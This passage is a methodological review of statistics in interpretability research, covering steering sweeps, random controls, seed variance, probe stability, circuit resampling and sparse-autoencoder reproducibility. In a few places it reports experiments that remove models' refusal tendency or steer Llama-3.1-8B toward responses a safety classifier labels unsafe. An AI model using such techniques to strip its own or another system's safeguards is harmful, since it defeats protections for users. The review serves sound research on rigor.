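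All the detection rates were calculated from answers that were coherent or denied having mental states. At high strengths, this can hide how rare detection is. If only 5% of 821 steered answers meet that criterion, 41 remain, and 12 claims of detection give a rate of 29%. Those claims are only 1.5% of all the steered answers, so readers need both figures.

For Llama 3.1 405B, Lederman and Mahowald tested strengths 3 to 11 but reported results for 7 to 10. To be included, a strength needed at least 5% usable answers at every layer and a peak detection rate of at least 25%. The second requirement selects strengths by the result itself, so the average over the remaining strengths is probably higher than the average over the whole sweep.

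*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports evidence from Gemma3-27B that detection doesn't depend on a single direction that promotes "yes". If it did, the difference between two concept vectors could trigger detection with one sign but not with both. Both signs worked for 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model often detected, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it seldom detected. General disruption could also work with both signs, but it wouldn't explain the contrast between the two groups unless the second group's vectors were shorter.

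### Giving the controls the same search

Controls must go through the same search as the tested direction. A random vector tried only at the setting where that direction did best is at the same disadvantage as a baseline tried at only one layer.

As with networks that have random weights, the researcher repeats the full sweep for each of $k$ random directions, with the same prompts and coherence limit, and records the best results. If the tested direction is no different from the random ones, each of the $k+1$ directions is equally likely to rank first. If $b$ of the random directions do at least as well as the tested one, the p-value is

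$$p = \frac{b+1}{k+1}.$$

With $k$ random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$. For ten directions this is 0.09, so the test can't reach 0.05 even if the tested direction beats them all. It takes 19 directions to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. In the running example, 19 full sweeps would need about 1.5 million responses. A smaller grid fixed in advance would need fewer.

Choosing the setting on held-out data keeps chance from inflating the tested direction's score, but the chosen setting may still suit that direction better than others. If random directions are tested only at that setting, the result supports a claim about that setting alone. In Lindsey's results, random vectors did nothing at strength 2, where concept vectors worked well, but scored 9% when they were longer. The fairer comparison is 20% for concept vectors against 9% for random ones, although the concept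 vectors also had to meet the stricter test of naming the right concept.

The same applies to control questions. Hahami and colleagues asked their control questions at all 40 settings, so readers can compare the largest shift on each kind of question. Pearson-Vogel also tried different ranges of layers with one control question. The increase in "yes" stayed very slight and was largest at different layers from the ones that worked best for the introspection question.

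Comparisons between models can be unfair in the same way. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* chose layer 37 and strength 4 because they gave ordinary Gemma its highest rate of detecting and naming concepts. When it tested a version with its tendency to refuse requests removed, it lowered the strength to 2 because higher strengths damaged that version's answers. At strength 2, the modified version's detection rate was 63.8% and ordinary Gemma's was 10.8%. But the paper's figures for easily and rarely detected concepts imply that ordinary Gemma detects about 37% at strength 4. If each model used a strength that suited it, the gap would be closer to 27 points than to 53. The modified version also had false positives in 7.3% of trials, while ordinary Gemma had none.

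### Why random directions can be too easy to beat

A random vector of the right length can still be a weak control. In a residual stream with 3,584 dimensions, its cosine similarity with any particular direction is typically about 0.02. Most of its length may therefore fall in directions that later layers hardly use. A vector computed from real activations is much more likely to affect the output, even if it has nothing to do with the behaviour being tested.

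Shih and colleagues compared directions of equal length. They started with prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, then tried to restore the correct task by adding a vector built from the outputs of selected attention heads on correct prompts. The score is the increase in the model's preference for the right answer, divided by the increase from patching in activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and all later layers. For each model, they chose one task, layer and strength on calibration data, then measured the effect on 64 new prompts.

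In Qwen, on the task of changing verbs from present to past tense, the vector scored 0.544 and a random direction scored 0.175. Three structured directions of the same length scored 0.612 to 0.665. Two of them came from the difference between correct and shuffled prompts for the same task, so their success isn't surprising. The third was built for a different task and did at least as well as the vector built for this one, so the vector was less specific than the random control alone would have suggested.

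In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish scored 0.824, while the comparison directions scored between −0.316 and 0.085. This is much better evidence that the direction matters, but the layer and strength had been chosen for the tested vector, and the other directions might have scored higher at other settings. In Qwen, the tested vector had the same advantage and still scored lower than the comparison directions, so the failure there is more convincing than the success in Llama.

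A sweep should include structured control vectors as well as random ones. A researcher can use steering vectors for other behaviours, or rebuild the tested vector after shuffling the labels on the original examples. Shuffling keeps the source of the activations but removes the intended contrast. Both kinds of control need to have the same length as the tested vector and go through the same search.

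### Strengths locked on tuning data

Kelkar and colleagues chose their strengths on separate data. They took vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge from an existing library and compared them with a targeted vector built from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They also took the layer from the library, so they only had to tune the strength and its sign. The benchmark had 300 questions in which the user stated an opinion, each shown with the two possible answers in both orders.

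For each of five splits, they used half the questions to choose the strength at which a vector's effect differed most, in the expected direction, from the average effect of ten random vectors at the same strength. They then fixed the strength chosen most often and measured the vector's effect at that strength on three test sets of 150 questions.

The test sets partly overlapped with the data used to choose the locked strength. Tuning and test questions were separate within each split, but the strength depended on all five splits, and 18 to 22 questions in each test set had appeared in the tuning half of another split. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured the effect. At most about a seventh of the inflation in the tuning scores should carry over to the test scores, and this amount is probably small because there were only eight nonzero strengths to choose from.

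The three test sets also overlap, since their 450 entries come from only 300 questions, so they don't count as three replications. Tuning and testing also used the same ten random vectors, so a strength at which those vectors happened to have little effect could look good in both.

| Vector | Change in sycophancy score, Gemma | Change in sycophancy score, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted vector | −0.88 | −1.97 |
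| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Ten random vectors, same strength as the roles | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Ten random vectors, same strength as the targeted vector | −0.22 | −1.10 |

The three roles averaged 68% of the targeted vector's reduction on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. But on Qwen, random vectors at the targeted vector's strength achieved 56% of its reduction, so the roles' 98% is much less impressive than it sounds.

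With ten random vectors, no ranking test could reach 0.05 for either model. If the effects of random vectors are normally distributed, we can estimate p-values more finely from their spread. On Gemma, the effects of the three roles are 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average, which gives a p-value of about 0.025 or less for each. On Qwen, they are 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond, with p-values of roughly 0.08 to 0.20. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that part of the effect on Qwen may come from sensitivity to any perturbation.

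Vectors for other roles provide a structured control. At the same strength on Gemma, the Peacekeeper vector changed the score by −0.05 and the Pacifist vector by +0.10, so the reduction from the Skeptic vector seems to depend on its direction. On Qwen, subtracting the Peacekeeper vector at strength 200 lowered the score by 0.71, about as much as adding a random vector did.

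## Seed variance from prompts, probes and random controls

Kelkar and colleagues drew ten random vectors because a single one could have been unusually weak or strong. Researchers rerun other parts of an experiment for the same reason and report a mean and standard deviation over, say, five seeds. The meaning of these figures depends on what the seed changed. For example, one team may have drawn new prompts five times, while another trained the same probe five times on identical data.

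### What a seed can change

| What a new seed redraws | Claim that the repetition tests | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts used for scoring | The effect holds for other prompts of the same kind | Other kinds of prompt |
| Examples used to build a probe or direction | The method works with other training examples | Other test prompts, if these stay the same |
| Starting weights of a probe | The score doesn't depend on where training began | Other data |
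| Random control | The tested component differs from random ones in general, not just from one draw | Structured controls |
| Generated text | The rate on these prompts doesn't depend on lucky wording | Other prompts |

A seed for the data split changes the first two at once, since it divides one pool into training and test examples. The model stays fixed in all five cases, so none shows whether training the model again would give the same result.

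More repetitions of one kind can't make up for too few of another. Responses to the same prompt are correlated, like Robbani's questions about the same pair of personas. In the running example, one response to each of 100 prompts gives a standard error of 0.05. If responses to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, collecting ten per prompt reduces the standard error only to 0.037. Collecting one response to each of 1,000 prompts would reduce it to 0.016 with the same total number of responses.

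The spread between seeds would also understate the uncertainty here. Across ten runs with new text but the same prompts, the mean would appear to have a standard error of 0.011, less than a third of the true 0.037.

### A random control in Pythia 1B

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied induction heads, the attention heads that help a model predict "B" after "A" when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. Xu tested this on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens with randomly chosen A and B. The open model Pythia 1B predicted B correctly in 4.05% of them.

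To find the heads responsible, Xu measured how strongly each head attends from the second A to the token after the first A. In 11 heads, this attention was at least ten times what even attention to all positions would give. Setting the output of these heads to zero reduced accuracy to 0%. As a control, Xu removed the same number of other heads from the same layers, chosen at random with one seed. Accuracy rose to 36.05%, almost nine times the baseline.

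Xu looked for heads in these layers that suppress the copying of patterns, which could explain the rise. Removing only the likeliest candidates didn't reproduce it, and leaving them out of the random set didn't eliminate it. Xu then drew eight more random sets for each of three models.

| Model | No heads removed | First random set | Mean of eight more sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
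| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65% to 28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75% to 1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85% to 15.60% |

In OLMo 1B, all nine sets left accuracy close to the baseline and the first set was the median, so one seed was representative. In Pythia, the first set was the most extreme of the nine. One other set also had a large effect, and the remaining seven averaged 5.1%.

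The 36.05% accuracy has a standard error of about 1 percentage point over 2,000 sequences, so removing that particular set of heads does raise accuracy on this kind of sequence. But one set can't establish the average effect of removing random heads from these layers. That requires many sets, and even with eight, the mean has a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish 8.02% from the baseline.

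The random controls support Xu's claim about the induction heads. In all three models, removing the heads with strong induction attention reduced accuracy more than removing any of the nine random sets. With nine random sets, the p-value for one model can't be below 0.1, but if the chosen heads were no different from the others, they would rank first in all three models only once in 1,000 times.

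Xu recommends at least five seeds when a random control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, and considers one seed adequate when the effect is small and one-sided. This saves computation, but it means deciding whether to run more seeds from a single draw, which may be unrepresentative. A researcher who drew one of the milder sets first in Pythia would have stopped there, without learning that another set could raise accuracy to 36%.

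Xu's main comparison uses a shorter list of heads with stronger induction attention, but its controls still come from one seed. For OLMoE, removing the four chosen heads reduced accuracy from 4.80% to 0%, while removing four random heads reduced it to 1.30%. The drop from removing random heads was almost three-quarters as large, which is enough to require more seeds under Xu's own rule. None of the nine random sets in the table reduced OLMoE's accuracy below 3.85%, so the 1.30% may be another unusual draw, although those sets were matched to a longer list of heads.

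### Three seeds for a syntax probe

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, used seeds to set the starting weights of their probes. They studied sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is the one leaving, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. On 48 items in English, Chinese and German, they compared how often the model itself scores the right name higher, the accuracy from applying the model's output layer to activations at an earlier layer, and the accuracy of a linear probe. They took the best result over layers for the last two, and also over combinations of token positions for the probe.

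In all seven models, the probe did at least as well as the readout through the output layer, which did at least as well as the model's own answers. Lu and colleagues trained each probe with three seeds and reported the first seed's results in their main results. The standard deviation across seeds was largest for the base version of Gemma-4 E4B, at 0.064, or about three of the 48 items. For the other six models it was at most 0.052.

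Variation of this size can't explain the largest gaps, such as the one in the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, where the probe scored 0.938 and the model's answers 0.594. In Gemma-4 E4B base, though, the reported order depends on the seed. The first seed's probe accuracy was 0.604, equal to the readout and above the model's answers, at 0.562. The mean over three seeds was 0.569, which is below the readout and less than one item above the model's answers. Lu and colleagues treat Gemma as a boundary case, which seems right.

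A linear probe doesn't have to depend on its starting weights. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting weights if it runs long enough. Lu and colleagues used no penalty and stopped after 100 passes through the data. Their probes also had far more input features than training examples, so many different boundaries could separate the examples perfectly, and the starting weights helped determine which one the probe learned.

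Adding a penalty would bring the variation between seeds close to zero, but it wouldn't make the 48 items more informative. Lu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty from the items with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the dataset with replacement and recalculates the result. They kept translations of the same sentence together, which left 16 groups. The 95% intervals for individual accuracies were 0.23 to 0.42 wide.

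The three seeds also share any inflation from choosing the best layer and token positions, because the choice is based on the same 48 items for each seed. An uninformative probe's accuracy on 48 independent items has a standard error of 0.072. Gemma's 0.604 is 1.4 standard errors above chance, about what the best of eight independent uninformative probes would score. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best probe makes their reported scores somewhat optimistic.

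### When each seed draws new prompts

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) changed much more with each seed in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, which tested whether a direction found in one model also works in another. For every ordered pair among 11 models, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's. They then passed the first model's direction through this map and applied the mapped direction in the second model.

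One of the directions makes a model refuse requests, and another makes it choose the right answer to multiple-choice questions, including science questions from ARC. Armstrong and colleagues measured recovery, which is the improvement from the carried direction as a percentage of the improvement from the second model's own direction.

Each of five seeds used new prompts to build the directions, new prompts to fit the map, and new random control directions. The evaluation prompts stayed the same. The table shows how much the average over all pairs varied between seeds, and two bootstrap intervals for the overall mean.

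| Direction and prompts used to fit the map | Mean recovery | Range across five seeds | 95% interval, resampling pairs | 95% interval, resampling models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, ordinary questions | 54% | 53% to 55% | 47% to 59% | 37% to 70% |
| Refusal, plus 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts | 102% | 99% to 108% | 101% to 104% | 99% to 107% |
| ARC, ordinary questions | 16% | 4% to 22% | 2% to 30% | −23% to 46% |
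| ARC, plus answers to 10 questions | 43% | 14% to 65% | 31% to 53% | 8% to 69% |
| ARC, plus answers to 200 questions | 88% | 84% to 95% | 81% to 93% | 66% to 101% |

Seeds mattered most when the map relied on a few prompts from the task. With ten ARC questions, a paper with one seed could have reported a recovery of 14% or 65%. Averaging over 90 pairs didn't help, probably because all pairs in a run used the same ten questions. Recovery for a single pair had a standard deviation of 28 points across seeds, so if each pair had drawn its own questions, the average over 90 pairs would have had a standard deviation of only about 3 points.

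A single seed can also create a false pattern. In the first run, Armstrong and colleagues fitted a map for a sentiment probe using the first reviews on the list instead of a random sample. In the smaller samples, these reviews happened to be all positive. Accuracy then did not rise steadily as they added reviews, an irregularity absent with the other four seeds.

The mean can also hide occasional failures. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs, but 44% in the worst. Six of the eight weakest runs carried a direction into Llama-3.2-1B. That model's own direction has a fairly small effect, so a given shortfall is a larger percentage of that effect.

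Resampling models gives intervals two to three times as wide as resampling pairs does, because the pairs are not independent. The 110 pairs contain only 11 models, each appearing in 20 pairs. If one model is hard to steer with a carried direction, recovery will be low in all ten pairs where it is the target. With the map from ordinary questions, average refusal recovery ranged from 12% for Qwen2.5-7B to 81% for Gemma-2-2B.

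Suppose recovery is the sum of a part that depends on the source model, a part that depends on the target model, and a remainder specific to the pair, with variances $S$, $T$ and $E$. If these are independent, the mean over $n$ sources and $n$ targets has a variance of

$$\frac{S+T}{n} + \frac{E}{n^2}.$$

Resampling pairs treats all $n^2$ values as independent and estimates $(S+T+E)/n^2$ instead. When most of the variation lies between models, the resulting interval is too narrow by a factor of up to $\sqrt{n}$, or about 3.2 for ten models.

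The choice of interval can change a conclusion. For ARC with ordinary questions, resampling pairs gives an interval that excludes zero, but resampling models gives one that includes it. The small variation between seeds is an even more misleading guide to precision in the first row, where the five averages lie within 2 points of each other but the interval from resampling models is 33 points wide. More seeds would make the average for these 11 models more precise, but a claim about language models in general needs more models.

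### Circuits from resampled prompts

New prompts can change which components a researcher finds, as well as how large their effects appear. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this for circuits, the sets of components and connections that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour. To find a circuit, researchers score each connection by activation patching, average the scores over prompts and keep the most important connections. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, so this sweep has far more cells than the others described here.

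Méloux and colleagues repeated the full search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each of which typically leaves out about 37% of the original prompts and repeats others. They used three tasks: completing a range of years with a later year, naming the recipient in a sentence, and matching a verb to a singular or plural noun. They measured the overlap between circuits as Fu and colleagues did for sets of layers, dividing the number of elements in both by the number in at least one.

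| Task | Model | Average overlap | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 21% |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 21% |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 66% |
| Recipient | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 69% |
| Recipient | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 11% |
| Verb form | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 80% |
| Verb form | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 75% |
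| Verb form | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 8% |

The average overlap was 0.561. If two circuits have 20 connections each, an overlap of 0.33 means they share about 10, and an overlap of 0.67 means they share 16.

Méloux and colleagues trace the instability to variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score across prompts was typically about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, it was often larger than the mean. The average score can still be reliable, since an average over 100 prompts is accurate to about 10% when the standard deviation equals the mean. But the search either keeps a connection or drops it, so small errors can change the circuit when several connections score close to the cutoff.

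The later-year task gives the most worrying result. Its circuits overlap little but reproduce the model's answers about equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one over another. In the Llama models, the circuits for the other two tasks disagree with the model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so they are poor explanations whether or not they are stable.

Average overlap was higher with new datasets (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799). Méloux and colleagues suggest that the mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than to sampling noise. However, for Llama-3.2-1B on the recipient task, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts with bootstrap data but only 15% with new datasets. Resampling the same prompts is unlikely to cause such a difference, so something else in the set-up probably differed too.

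They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only GPT-2 small on the verb task passes. The threshold is strict for small circuits, because two circuits with seven connections each have an overlap of only 0.75 if they share six.

Reporting how often each connection appears across circuits would tell readers more. Méloux and colleagues counted connections across 330 circuits for the later-year task in GPT-2 small, varying the data and the search method. Only 464 connections appeared in any circuit, and four of them appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher could make a fairly confident claim about those four and a weaker one about the rest.

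### Reporting the best seed

Choosing the best of several seeds adds another dimension to the sweep, so a researcher with 32 layers and five seeds has 160 scores to choose from. If steering does nothing and the errors are independent, the best rate in the running example averages 0.63, compared with 0.60 for one seed. The increase is smaller if the seeds use the same prompts, because their errors are correlated.

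Choosing which control to report can also bias the comparison. Someone who draws five random directions and reports only the weakest makes the tested direction look better than it is, even though its score stays the same.

Averaging over seeds before choosing a layer avoids searching over seeds as well as layers. It also reduces the effect of random starting weights on the choice, as when Carmichael chose a layer by its average over seven probe seeds. If all the seeds use the same prompts, averaging doesn't reduce the effect of which prompts were chosen.

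### Rerunning only the winning setting

A common check is to rerun the best setting from a sweep with several new seeds. Guérand and Nguyen (2026) did this in *Topological Steering* for a new kind of steering vector, built from clusters in a model's activations on harmful prompts instead of the average of all those activations. Their score measures how much better this vector separates held-out harmful prompts from held-out harmless ones than an ordinary difference of averages does.

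Guérand and Nguyen searched over layers 8 to 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and many other settings, then reran the leading candidates with five new seeds. For the final setting, the improvement ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 (95% interval 0.0065 to 0.0119). Their main table gives both this mean and the best value, which is 38% higher. They take the five positive results as evidence that the improvement isn't due to run-to-run noise.

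The five runs show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky seed. But Guérand and Nguyen held the data split fixed in these runs, and their search ranked settings by the same score on held-out activations. If the winning setting happened to suit those prompts, it would suit them in all five runs. The interval excludes this source of error, and measuring it would require new prompts.

In general, suppose the error in a cell's score has a part from the data with variance $D$ and an independent part from the seed with variance $R$, both normally distributed. After selection, new seeds remove the luck in the second part but leave the luck in the first. The share of the inflation that remains is on average

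$$\frac{D}{D+R}.$$

If the running example has 800 independent cells, no real effect, and equal variances from prompts and generated text, the best cell scores about 0.66. When the researcher reruns that cell on the same 100 prompts with ten new seeds, the average falls to about 0.58. The spread between those runs gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 0.60, so the effect looks small but well established, even though the average would be 0.50 with new prompts.

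The behavioural results in *Topological Steering* have a similar problem. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, labelled 51.0% of responses to harmful prompts unsafe without steering and 69.2% with it, an increase of 19 out of 104 prompts. Guérand and Nguyen chose the final setting from a shortlist by the combined increase in unsafe labels from this classifier and another, apparently on the same prompts. The increase is probably partly real, but it needs a test on prompts that didn't influence the choice.

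### Choosing a restart without test labels

It is legitimate to train a probe several times and keep one version, provided that the choice doesn't use the test labels. Contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised probe that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, works this way. It takes pairs of statements that answer the same question with "yes" and "no", and trains a probe to give each statement a probability of being true. With $p_+$ and $p_-$ for the two probabilities, training minimises the average of

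$$\bigl(p_+ - (1-p_-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Both terms can be computed without knowing which statement is true.

Training can produce different probes depending on the starting weights, so Burns and colleagues trained the probe ten times and kept the version with the lowest loss. The loss doesn't use the test labels, so this choice can't favour a probe that matches them by chance. Choosing the version with the highest test accuracy would be a search over ten probes. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that the probe detects truth, because other properties that differ between the two statements can also satisfy both terms of the loss.

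Burns and colleagues did use the labels for one small selection. Their method finds two groups of answers but can't tell which group is the true one, so they reported the higher accuracy of the two possible assignments. A probe that guesses at random would then score about 0.54 on average on 100 independent test examples.

Armstrong and colleagues compared choosing a source model without labels to choosing one in hindsight. When they fitted maps on ordinary questions only, the refusal direction recovered 54% on average across all source models. They then inserted the mapped activations into each target, measured how much its next-token predictions changed on ordinary prompts, and chose the source with the smallest change. This raised recovery to 67%. Choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80%, but that requires measuring refusals in the target first.

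## Seed variance from retraining the model or the feature dictionary

A seed also sets a language model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so training the same design with a new seed produces a different model. A result found in one model may not hold in another.

Seed variance matters when a paper makes a claim about a kind of model, for instance that transformers of a certain size represent truth in their middle layers. The unit of replication for such a claim is a trained model, so testing the claim again requires another model. Running ten thousand prompts through a single model still gives a sample size of one, because the prompts all test the same model.

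### Dividing a budget between models and prompts

Suppose a researcher measures an effect in $S$ models trained with different seeds, using $n$ new prompts for each. Let $\sigma_M$ be the standard deviation of the true effect between models, and $\sigma_P$ the standard deviation of the results between prompts within one model. The mean over all the models has a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_P^2}{Sn}.$$

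Adding prompts reduces only the second term. The table uses a between-model standard deviation of 0.04 and a per-prompt standard deviation of 0.5, the value for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.50.

| Models | Prompts per model | Total prompts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 500 | 2,500 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 250 | 2,500 | 0.016 |

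Testing five models on 2,500 prompts in total, with different prompts for each model, gives half the standard error of testing one model on 10,000. If all five are tested on the same 500 prompts, their errors are correlated and the standard error could be as high as 0.029.

A researcher cannot estimate $\sigma_M$ from one model, so the usual error bar leaves it out. If there are several models, the researcher can estimate $\sigma_M^2$ by taking the variance of their average scores and subtracting $\sigma_P^2/n$, the part that comes from prompts. The estimate is rough when there are few models. With five, the 95% interval for $\sigma_M$ runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, even with unlimited prompts.

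### Fifty Pythia models

Few research groups can afford to train a language model many times, so most work of this kind relies on public collections. An early one is MultiBERTs (Sellam and colleagues, 2022), a set of 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 new versions of the Pythia models, which generate text. With the five originals, this gives ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the starting weights and the way documents are shuffled into training batches. At 160 million parameters, the collection also has runs that change only one of the two.

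Most seeds of a given model size had similar accuracy on standard tests, but their answers to individual questions differed. Van der Wal and colleagues compared answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two sets of science questions, kappa settled at about 0.5. With four options, each chosen equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer on about 62% of questions. The result on a particular prompt can therefore depend on the seed even when the average score is stable.

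Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. That alone is weak evidence of a problem, because the comparison covers 50 models on four tasks, and around five of the 200 scores would exceed the threshold by chance if accuracy is normally distributed. However, these two were also the only models whose training loss spiked, so something probably went wrong in training. A researcher who picked one of the ten at random would have had a one in five chance of studying an outlier without knowing it.

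Probes for seven properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, also gave similar scores across seeds. Each probe used a weighted average of all layers, so the scores can't show which layers vary most between runs.

### Which attention heads come back

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared training runs layer by layer. They trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, using 50 seeds for each configuration with 2, 4 or 8 layers and five for each with 12 layers.

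Two runs can learn the same heads in a different order, so it makes no sense to compare head 3 in one model with head 3 in another. Bali and colleagues instead chose one model as an anchor and compared the attention pattern of each of its heads with those of every head in the same layer of another model. They used 100 prompts and kept the highest cosine similarity for each anchor head. A head's stability is the average of these highest similarities over all the other models.

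The middle layers differed most between runs. In one 8-layer configuration, average stability was 1.0 at layer 1, fell to about 0.70 at layer 5, and rose again towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the least stable layer was generally 40% to 80% of the way through the model. Deeper models had a larger gap between their most and least stable layers. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, narrowed the gap with almost no change in performance.

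A stability of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds because even unrelated heads have some similarity, since attention weights are never negative and the first token can only attend to itself. Keeping the best match also raises the score, especially in layers whose heads resemble each other. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the middle layers are the most distinct from their neighbours, so the dip in stability there may come partly from having fewer near-duplicates to match. Even so, a claim about a particular middle-layer head is the least likely to hold in a retrained model.

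The residual stream appeared more stable than the attention heads at every depth. Bali and colleagues measured its stability with centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to each other. These scores are hard to compare with those for the heads, which measure the similarity of attention patterns on a different scale. Still, probes and steering vectors that use the whole stream may well vary less between runs than claims about single heads.

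### A detector retrained with three seeds

Retraining takes less compute when the model is a fine-tuned version of an existing one. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied models that flag unusual days in simulated records of office work. To test an explanation that attributes these flags to particular features inside the model, Angdembay removed five features and compared the change in the model's predictions with the change from a control edit. The control was as similar as possible to the removal but left the features in place. Angdembay's main finding was that the result depends heavily on the measure of similarity, since a small, deliberately chosen change to that measure could erase the difference between removal and control.

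To see whether this finding held for other training runs, Angdembay retrained a three-billion-parameter detector with three new seeds and found new features for each. Under the declared rule, a seed replicated the finding only if it passed every required test. One test required at least ten cases in which the removal had a large enough effect. Angdembay ran this test with two standard similarity measures, so each seed has two counts of such cases.

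| Seed | Cases where a control could be built, out of 600 | Cases with a large enough effect | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 67 | 4 and 3 | Did not replicate |
| 44 | 73 | 13 and 11 | Replicated |
| 45 | 64 | 8 and 9 | Did not replicate |

Only seed 44 met the rule. The other two seeds had too few usable cases, so they counted as failures to replicate, though Angdembay calls them "uninformative rather than contrary". In seed 45, the few usable cases pointed the same way as the original finding. One success in three is therefore not evidence that the finding is false for two of the three detectors.

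The retraining showed that the original detector was unusually easy to test. Angdembay could build controls for 196 of the same 600 cases in that detector, about three times as many as in any new one. The difference could come from the detector or the features, because each seed changed both.

### Feature dictionaries

Angdembay found the features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that decomposes activations into features from a learned dictionary. It approximates an activation vector $h$ as

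$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i,$$

where each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $b$ is a constant vector, and nearly all of the coefficients $z_i$ are zero. An encoder computes the coefficients, and training adjusts the encoder and the directions together to make the approximation close. In the common TopK design, only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token are kept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that gives it a large coefficient, and may then search thousands of features for one that predicts or steers a behaviour.

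If a model had one true list of features and autoencoders found it, retraining an autoencoder on the same activations should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by changing only the autoencoder's starting weights. They paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

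For Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared across seeds, compared with 42% of about 33,000 for a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. These matches are unlikely to be due to chance, because even the closest of 131,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would have a similarity of only about 0.07 to a given feature. With nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one dictionary appeared in none of the others.

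Many features found in only one dictionary had labels that described them well, so a convincing label doesn't show that a feature would reappear. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and larger values of $k$, and more with longer training and with an older design that penalises large coefficients instead of limiting their number.

A follow-up, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the missing features are less arbitrary than they seem. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They call about 52% of the features stable, because these reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% unstable, because these reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable features hurt the reconstruction of activations much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times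 as many to make up for the unstable features being active less often.

Gerasimov and colleagues propose that the unstable features are different descriptions of the same information. Suppose some information occupies a ten-dimensional subspace of the activation space. Many sets of directions can describe that subspace equally well, and the starting weights determine which set the autoencoder learns. The directions then change from run to run, but the subspace stays the same.

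In support of this, the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features also accounted well for those of other dictionaries. Some overlap is expected, because the unstable features cover roughly 60% of the dimensions, and any two subspaces that large overlap considerably. In a better test, a classifier trained on one dictionary to recognise unstable features from their directions worked almost as well on other dictionaries, which it could not do if the unstable directions were random.

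Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the proposed mechanism can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge it doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

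The measured overlap also depends on how long the autoencoder trains. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell quickly and then levelled off at about 8%. Short training therefore makes the method look less reproducible than it is, but longer training doesn't remove all the instability. Short training is probably not the main reason for the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, because they used 8 billion tokens. They also studied a different model and a larger dictionary, and required the encoder directions to match.

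Checking whether a feature reappears across seeds is a useful test of its label. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, automatic labels could still score well, but a much smaller share of features was stable across seeds.

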